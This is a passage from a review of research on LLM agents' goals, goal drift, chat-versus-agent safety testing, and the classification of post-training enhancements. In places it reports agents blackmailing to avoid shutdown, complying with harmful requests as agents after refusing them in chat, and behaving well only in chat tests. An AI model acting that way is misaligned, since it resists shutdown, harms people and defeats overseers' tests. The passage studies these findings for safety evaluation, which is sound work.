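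A defender of Dennett can reply that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behavior. It helps a great deal with the agent but not with the rock, whose behavior physics already predicts. Experiments can also distinguish between some of the rival goals, for example by giving the agent permission to edit the tests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions.

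Abel and colleagues generalise the point about observers. They start from four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. In Niels Bohr's example of the boundary choice, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

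Where an LLM agent's goal is located also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the boundary encloses only the weights, the system prompt is an external input, and the goal in it belongs to the user. If it encloses both the model and the harness, the goal is inside the agent, stored as text. The condition of adaptation is also open to interpretation. A model with frozen weights is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, so one observer can say that it adapts whenever new input changes its output, and another that it never adapts because the rule stays the same.

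Whether LLM agents have goals can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, as long as observers agree on the frame. Speed in physics also depends on a reference frame and can still be measured. The worry is that without an agreed frame, anything could count as an agent, and whether LLM agents have goals would be a matter of taste. Abel and colleagues admit that they have no formal proof and no settled principle for choosing a frame, but they suggest that observers could use Dennett's criterion and choose the one with the most predictive or explanatory power.

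Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, instead attribute the goals to a character that the model plays. A language model learns to continue text. If the text describes a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. The character can have goals, but the system that produces it, which they call the simulator, has "no agency of its own". Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person would choose an object at the start and stick to it. If a user asks a chat model to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation proceeds but never to a single one.

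They raise two difficulties for this view themselves. Their argument concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text, and they write that reinforcement learning may break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. The distinction also "starts to look a little moot" once the character can send email or move money, because a victim of fraud loses the same amount either way. And an agent can write its plan into its history, so it can commit itself in a way that the chat model in the guessing game did not. (They note that private notes would solve the problem in the game too.)

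They reply that role-play remains a useful idea for models with further training. They see no more reason than before to take a model's expressed desire for self-preservation literally, even though some training from human feedback had made models more likely to express one. Their view also predicts that the text so far should influence which part a model plays, so a user or a misleading history could turn it into a different character, whereas a model with a firm goal of its own should resist this.

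### Effort apart from ability

When an agent fails at a task, it may have lacked the ability or failed to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure the second possibility separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

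GD = (𝔼[*R*] − 𝔼[*R*₀]) / (𝔼[*R*\*] − 𝔼[*R*₀])

Here *R* is the model's actual result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best result the model could get by fully using its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The difficult part is *R*\*. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide naturally into subtasks, tested each model on the subtasks alone, and then simulated how well it would do if it performed every part equally well in the full task. All the tasks took place in Blocksworld, a text environment in which the model stacks blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall:

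| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite distractions and random changes to its actions | The same, plus building |
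| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at first | All of the above |

Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 18 cm. A model tested on measuring alone is accurate enough that it would find the best pair 80% of the time and otherwise build a tower of 16 cm. If it used this ability fully, its towers would average 17.6 cm. If they actually average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 16)/(17.6 − 16) ≈ 0.63. A second model measures less accurately, and its towers would average 17 cm at best. If they do average 17 cm, it scores 1 because it is using its full ability.

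Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the shortfall was within the margin of uncertainty.

The shortfall often came from too few measurements. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a single reading of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm. Averaging nine readings would reduce this error to a third. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably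 measure again, then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower.

The extra length of the input did not explain the decline. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Since every model received the same goal in the same kind of loop, these differences must come from the models themselves. The prompt still had some influence. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

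Everitt and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation of a low score. Developers may train models to keep their outputs short or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead of the one in the prompt, which is the only goal the score covers. The score can also be too high, because a model that makes little effort on the subtasks will appear less able than it is. The score is undefined if nothing the model does can affect the result. With blocks of equal height, for example, the formula gives 0/0. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of a mouse in a maze without cheese to make a similar point against an earlier measure, although they think that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with such cases.

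The models tested are also old by now. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Developers have since trained models on long runs with real tool results, so these findings are weak evidence about how hard current agents try.

### Holding on to a goal

Later studies test whether an agent keeps its goal over a long run. Arike and colleagues put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and no investment served both goals. News stories and emails from coworkers then favoured the other goal, but never ordered the model to switch. The researchers compared the share of the budget that went to companies fitting the assigned goal with the share in a run without this pressure.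 If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt, calling it the model's "one and only goal", reduced drift considerably in every case. With that prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

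In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o-mini, the one older model they included, still did. They then gave each newer model the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted in their own runs, mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

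In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions, without noting the change in the history. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

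A goal can therefore come from the accumulated history as well as from the prompt, the loop or the weights. For Qwen and the standard Sonnet, 15 steps of past behaviour outweighed the current instruction. This fits the role-play view, in which a model continues whatever role the text has established. But GPT-5.1 resisted the same kind of misleading history, so the weights seem to influence which text a model treats as its goal, even when the goal comes from the text. A general habit of obeying the system prompt doesn't fully explain this resistance. Qwen was among the models that drifted most easily, yet when a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, it followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family.

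These results come from about ten runs per condition and one GPT-4o-mini history. Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the task. Models often invested new money correctly but kept old shares they should have sold, and a clearer prompt removed the problem for GPT-5-mini. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second environment, a hospital emergency room, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task.

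### Looking for a goal inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether an agent isn't pursuing its goal or is pursuing it with wrong information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) therefore examines a model's internal activity as well. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares to reach a goal square. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. A conventional search program worked out which moves were optimal.

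All of the model's moves were optimal in grids without extra walls, but only 67% were optimal in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a bias towards one direction. When it had an intermediate goal, getting a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Such moves were rare, at about 3% of the total. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, a tendency in the weights sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

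To look inside the model, the researchers used a probe, a small network trained to extract particular information from a larger one. The probe used the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, to predict what each square of the grid contained. It was right for about 70% of squares. The resulting maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest grids, but they often missed walls.

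Arghal and colleagues then treated each decoded map as the model's own picture of the grid and asked whether its moves made sense on that map:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
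| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of those that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. The real grid accounts for the model's moves better than the decoded map does (about 87% against 82.5% on average). A mistake can also match a wrong map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The share of mistakes that fitted the map was indeed highest in grids with few walls (88%) and lowest in mazes (37%). Accuracy improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but a more lenient test would raise the score anyway.

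The probes also found some evidence of planning. They predicted the model's next action with 41.5% accuracy before it reasoned about its move and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Over the same period, accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to replace a general picture of the grid with a decision about the next step.

None of this shows that the model has a goal in the strong sense. The prompt gives the location of the goal square, and a model could represent that location without being disposed to go there. A better test is to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid text or just before the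 answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to rewriting the prompt, so the experiment did not isolate an internal goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a thing exists. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. However, goals are particularly hard to detect from raw weights, because very different sets of weights can compute the same thing. Arghal and colleagues had more success using the activations of a single model during a task.

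### Does conduct in chat predict conduct as an agent?

If a model's dispositions are in its weights, its answers in a chat should indicate how it will behave as an agent. But if they depend on the surrounding text, a harness may bring out different dispositions than a chat does. This matters for safety testing, which often involves describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to an agent's safety because an agent's situation differs from a questionnaire in four ways. First, an agent's input is less explicit. A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent might instead find an email about a software update, among messages about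 lunch and a fire safety document, and have to infer what the update means for it. Second, a questionnaire usually offers a few answers to choose from, while an agent writes long sequences of commands that may each look harmless. Third, an agent interacts with its environment over many steps and adjusts to the results. Fourth, the harness changes the model's internal processing by prompting it to plan and giving it memory.

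The evidence for these differences varies in quality. Models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, which makes any single questionnaire unreliable. Attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety training also succeed more often over long exchanges. Some of the evidence is about ability rather than honesty. A harness that organised a model's reasoning raised its success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this doesn't show that a harness makes a model more or less honest.

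Comparisons of the same model in both settings provide more direct evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A better-known result is that agents from all leading developers resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. This is less relevant here because it doesn't include the same models' answers to a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

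Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports much smaller effects. Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and analysed 60,112 of them. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The models answered either directly or in one of three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a harness in which a second call to the model criticised the first answer, and a map-reduce harness, which split each question into parts, had separate calls answer them, and combined the results.

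Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences from the direct rate were reliably smaller than 2 percentage points. In map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%.

Much of that drop came from a change in question format. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it passed on parts of a question. Gringras put the options back for five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in map-reduce, and 186 in map-reduce with the options restored. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while Llama 4, which had lost less, recovered none.

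Format also mattered without map-reduce. On one set of sycophancy questions, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. Scoring may explain part of this gap, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. When Gringras kept the format fixed, gave the full question to three calls and combined their answers, the harness made almost no difference. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the harness. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

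These results contradict Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young less than they appear to, because the ReAct and critic harnesses changed few of the things that distinguish an agent from a questionnaire:

| Difference | In a questionnaire | In a working agent | In the ReAct and critic harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A short description | Files, messages and tool results | The same short questions |
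| Output | An answer | Commands with real effects | Still an answer |
| Interaction | One exchange | Many steps with feedback | Little or none from outside |
| Internal processing | The model alone | Prompts to plan, memory | Prompts to reason or revise |

The ReAct harness offered only a calculator, a text search within the question and a scratchpad, and it called the model again only if the model used one of them. Of 14,441 runs with a record of their steps, 3,517 included a tool call. In the other three quarters, the model was a prompted model with a longer prompt. Gringras shows that putting a questionnaire inside a harness barely changes the average result if the question stays intact, but doesn't test whether a model that gives good answers also acts well when it has email and a shell. The comparisons by Andriushchenko and MacDiarmid come closer to testing that.

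Even for questionnaires, the averages hide large differences. Map-reduce hardly changed the overall rate of sycophancy, but it made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points on the same questions. The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions where the text didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the text did. Gringras estimated how reliably one combined safety score would describe a model across tests and harnesses at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras recommends testing each model in the harness in which people will use it.

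## New method or better wrapping: how researchers classify the advances

When an agent's score goes up, the cause may be a newly trained model, further training of an old one, or better software around it. These cost very different amounts, and different people can produce them, so forecasters and regulators want to know which one caused the gain. Researchers sort such advances using several schemes, some older than today's agents.

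### Five kinds of enhancement

In December 2023, when AutoGPT was still a standard example of an agent, Davidson, Denain and colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, called them post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five types.

Tool enhancements teach a model to use a new tool, as when OpenAI fine-tuned WebGPT to operate a browser. Prompting enhancements change the input text, for example by adding worked trajectories, as ReAct did. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise a model's calls, such as AutoGPT's loop. Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one, as Agentless does when it chooses among 20 patches. Data enhancements produce better fine-tuning data, such as records of an agent's successful runs.

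The types group advances by technique, not by whether the improvement is in the model's weights or in the system around it. Prompting and scaffolding don't change the weights, data enhancements do, and the other two types can do either. For example, WebGPT needed fine-tuning to use its browser, whereas a current model can often use a new tool after reading its description. The types also overlap, since an agent typically combines prompting, scaffolding and tools.

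### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a web-browsing test, so Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score without it, the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is *C*′/*C*.

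For example, if each doubling of training compute adds 6 points and a new harness adds 12, matching the harness would take two doublings, or four times the compute. Its gain is 4. In general, if a doubling adds *d* points and the enhancement adds *g*, then

CEG = 2^(*g*/*d*)

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They mostly looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain is above 20. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

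These are some of their estimates, with one case of each type. LATS is an agent that searches a tree of possible actions:

| Type | Case | CEG | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | WebGPT answering questions with a browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS on short programming problems | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
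| Solution choice | Picking the best of 100 answers to mathematics problems | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a model's own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the measurable enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. But the enhancements in the middle three rows get their gains partly by using more compute every time someone uses the model.

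The gain is exponential in *g*/*d*, so small errors in either number change it a lot. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 71 and ReAct 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 took roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 15 points higher. From this, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 10^(39/15) ≈ 400, which they called very uncertain. If GPT-4 had scored 20 points higher, the same calculation would have given about 90.

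They also made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, using a different family of models and tests that were mostly less mathematical. The first estimate relied on PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, so extra compute looked less useful than it was. In the second, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless.

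The measure doesn't work for many agents. In the earlier example of a bug in one of 1,024 versions of a program, no amount of training would let a single call do better than guessing, so *d* is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for such cases and suggested comparing two agent designs instead. That is easier now that there are many agent benchmarks, but the result still depends on the model. The persistent plan that Fan and colleagues tested clearly raised the score of only the smallest model, so no single figure describes the gain from planning. Gundlach and colleagues also note that harnesses have become much more complex since 2023.

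The research group Epoch AI later used the same measure for models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, it fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores, then calculated how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Results for Claude suggested that the training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally to the gain. Epoch AI had to guess which model each reasoning model was based on, and it describes the estimates as highly uncertain.

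### Unhobbling and elicitation

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, divides AI progress into compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that limit a model's performance. Early language models, for example, worked much like a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Aschenbrenner's examples of unhobbling are training from human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolding, tools, longer context windows and other improvements in post-training.

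In the abstract of a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar (2024), Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold combined. Unhobbling has no such rate because it is hard to put on the same scale. The main evidence for its size comes from METR's agent tasks. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later versions with better training, tools and harnesses completed nearly 40%. The first gain came from training and the second from both training and software, so these numbers don't show how much the harness contributed.

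Safety evaluators use the word "elicitation" for a similar set of methods. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* applies it to practices that raise a model's performance after training, from careful prompts to external tools. The institute, a UK government body, cares more about finding the upper limit of what a model can do than about explaining progress, because it doesn't want safety tests to underestimate the model. METR's guidelines (2024) similarly advise evaluators with several fine-tuned versions or harnesses to use whichever performs best.

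Both words imply that the ability was already there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats this as a question to investigate. It defines elicitation as making behaviours more reliable when the model could already reach them in practice, and creation as expanding what the model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so knowing which method was used isn't enough to tell elicitation from creation. As with pass@*k*, the distinction is difficult to draw because what a model can reach depends on how many attempts it gets.

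Sang and colleagues divide agents into pipeline-based and model-native, a division that does not match these categories. Scaffolding and post-training both count as unhobbling, but this division places scaffolding in the pipeline and post-training in the model.

### A better model or a better system

Classifying an advance also requires saying what improved. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on an agent benchmark. The scores are a comparison of the models if both ran in the same harness, but of two complete agents if each model ran in a harness optimised for it.

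The paper therefore asks evaluators to declare two things in advance. The "candidate boundary" specifies what belongs to the thing under test. The "condition policy" specifies whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies on purpose. Different claims then need different evidence:

| Claim | What may differ | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another | Only the model | Both models with the same harness, tools, environment, grading and budget |
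| One agent is better than another | The model, prompts, memory, tools and anything else the developer supplies | Both agents on the same tasks, under the same rules for grading, safety and resources |
| A result is robust | Conditions chosen in advance | The same model or agent under all of those conditions, with the range of scores |

Changing the prompt can test whether a model's result is robust, but changing a complete agent's prompt makes it a different agent. A commercial product can fairly compete with other agents, but if researchers use it as a harness to rank models, the ranking may partly measure how compatible each model is with that product. By these definitions, ARC Prize's Standard score is evidence about models, and its Provider Adapter score is evidence about systems.

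Zhu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no reference harness is neutral, which seriously limits the first kind of claim. Fan and colleagues found that Mistral Medium 3.5 performed about as well as Nemotron-3 550B with one set of tools and far worse with another, although both comparisons were controlled. Calling one model better without naming a harness therefore also requires the third kind of evidence. Showing that one harness is better requires running the same model in both, with enough reruns to rule out chance.

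### Degrees of agency

Measuring how agentic a system is differs from classifying advances. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) names four characteristics that make a system more agentic: pursuing a goal without instructions on how to reach it, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if it had a goal, and planning over long periods. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes systems by their autonomy, their power to affect their environment, the complexity of their goals and their generality.

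A system can move along these autonomy scales without any technical advance. When an AutoGPT user approves its next fifty commands in advance, the program becomes more autonomous but no more capable. Better context compaction may raise an agent's score without making it more autonomous. A regulator worried about unsupervised action needs this kind of scale, but forecasting where next year's gains will come from requires a classification of advances.

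### Three advances, sorted

The schemes can be tested on three advances: a new tool interface, reinforcement learning on tool use, and step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompt and later became part of training.

| Scheme | New tool interface | Reinforcement learning on tool use | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Tool use or scaffolding | Tool use or data | Prompting at first, no clear type later |
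| Aschenbrenner | Unhobbling | Unhobbling | Unhobbling both times |
| Elicitation or creation | Usually elicitation | Depends on what the model could already reach | Elicitation at first, disputed later |
| Sang and colleagues | Pipeline | Model-native | Pipeline, then model-native |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Better system | Better model, if tested in one harness | Better system, then better model |

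**A new tool interface** is the easiest advance to classify, because the weights stay the same. OpenClaw's full adapter, which let the model edit files directly, more than tripled its score, and nearly everyone would call that wrapping. Training can still explain part of such a gain. A developer who switches to the standard tool formats that Anthropic trained Claude on changes only the interface, but benefits from that training.

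The 2023 scheme has no obvious place for reinforcement learning on tool use, which Mehta and colleagues used to train Kimi K2.7 Code. Its closest examples are WebGPT, which it lists under tools, and training from human feedback, which it lists under data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should separate data from algorithms because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Even with that separation, a reinforcement learning environment is hard to classify because it is a program that generates training data as the model acts.

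The assumption that such enhancements take little compute is also getting weaker. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models it studied had probably taken up to 20% more compute than the models they started from, whereas most fine-tuning in 2023 added less than 1%. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

Davidson and colleagues counted chain of thought as a prompting enhancement, which needs no training. Two years later, Epoch AI counted the training of reasoning models as a major algorithmic innovation. In both, the model writes out intermediate steps, and both were estimated to give about a tenfold gain on some tests. A forecaster who multiplied the two gains to get a hundredfold gain might count part of the same improvement twice. The overlap depends on how much GPT-4o already reasoned step by step in Epoch AI's baseline.

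Testing an old and a new model, each with and without a harness trick, can show whether the gains from the harness and from training overlap. Suppose the old model scores 40 without the trick and 50 with it, and the new model, trained to do the same thing by itself, scores 50 without it and 51 with it. Someone who tests the harness on the old model credits it with 10 points, and someone who compares the models without the trick credits training with 10 points. The total improvement is only 11 points because both gains come from the same technique, used first as wrapping around the old model and later trained into the new one.

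Epoch AI expects more techniques to move in this direction. In August 2025, it predicted that multi-agent systems based on elaborate prompts would not last, because developers would train agents to work together.

Some harnesses are harder to train into a model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) recorded a model's runs in a harness, then trained a second model of the same size to reproduce them without the harness. They used tiny networks, with about 680,000 parameters, on nested brackets and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The harnesses searched through possible moves and backtracked from bad ones. The second model did little better than the original model without a harness, and more data and longer training made almost no difference.

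Larger models did learn the search. On familiar kinds of problems, at least, a model of the original size could also match a simpler harness that only deleted the last few tokens after an error and tried again. The results were similar for a real language model on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% in a harness that called it 85 times, while a copy trained on the transcripts levelled off at about 36% with a single output. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap, though it was probably better at mathematics to begin with.

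Gai and colleagues also prove that a model of limited depth can't absorb certain harnesses. One example is a harness that finds out whether any route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The model only has to determine whether a particular link exists. The harness keeps a list of the points reached so far, queries the model about links from them, and adds new points until it reaches the target or has no links left to check.

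Without the harness, the model has to find the whole route itself. Routes can be arbitrarily long, but the model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) holds, no such model of reasonable size can solve every case, even if it writes out reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the network being searched. Current reasoning models can write far more than that, so the proof doesn't rule out their learning to do the search themselves. In an experiment with modular arithmetic, a model trained to write longer reasoning eventually did better than a short-reasoning model in a search harness.

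Knowledge can also enter an agent through its harness instead of its weights. Davidson and colleagues classify training a small model on a larger model's answers as a data enhancement. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini, which helped it more than the harnesses it wrote for itself and required no training.

### Forecasts and rules based on compute

The classification matters for forecasts because sources of progress may continue at different rates. Suppose again that a doubling of training compute adds 6 points. Over two years compute quadruples, which adds 12 points, and better harnesses add another 12. A forecaster who attributes all 24 points to compute will predict another 24 from the next quadrupling, but the gain will be only 12 if harnesses stop improving.

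Existing estimates don't resolve this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also says that none of the published estimates it reviewed fully captures post-training. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several enhancements target the same task, so the separate gains can't simply be multiplied. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* is, by its own description, incomplete and partly guesswork.

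Rules based on training compute can miss these gains. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Fine-tuning that uses 1% as much compute brings the total to 5.05 × 10²⁴, still about half the threshold. If the fine-tuning has a gain of 5, the model performs on the relevant tasks like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A better harness can have the same effect without adding to the training total.

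Many more people can make such improvements than can train a leading model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and at 0.01% it would cost $5,000. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that hardware limits may slow progress but can't prevent every gain from better algorithms.

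Compute thresholds are still useful, because an enhancement usually helps with a narrower range of tasks than additional training does and needs a capable model to work on. Evaluators can use a threshold to identify models that deserve closer examination, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe. To establish that a model is safe, they have to test it with the best enhancements available and allow for later ones.

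Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded as little as 10% of the time. Developers may need a smaller buffer if they can monitor how people use a model and restrict risky modifications. But METR (2024) notes that outsiders could also steal a model's weights and enhance it where developers couldn't monitor it.

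Nobody has a reliable way to set the size of the buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements because its framework acknowledged the uncertainty but did not state how large a buffer it allowed. The assessment also calls for more detail on how the company accounts for reasoning models. Enhancements can improve these models much more because users can often use more compute on each answer.
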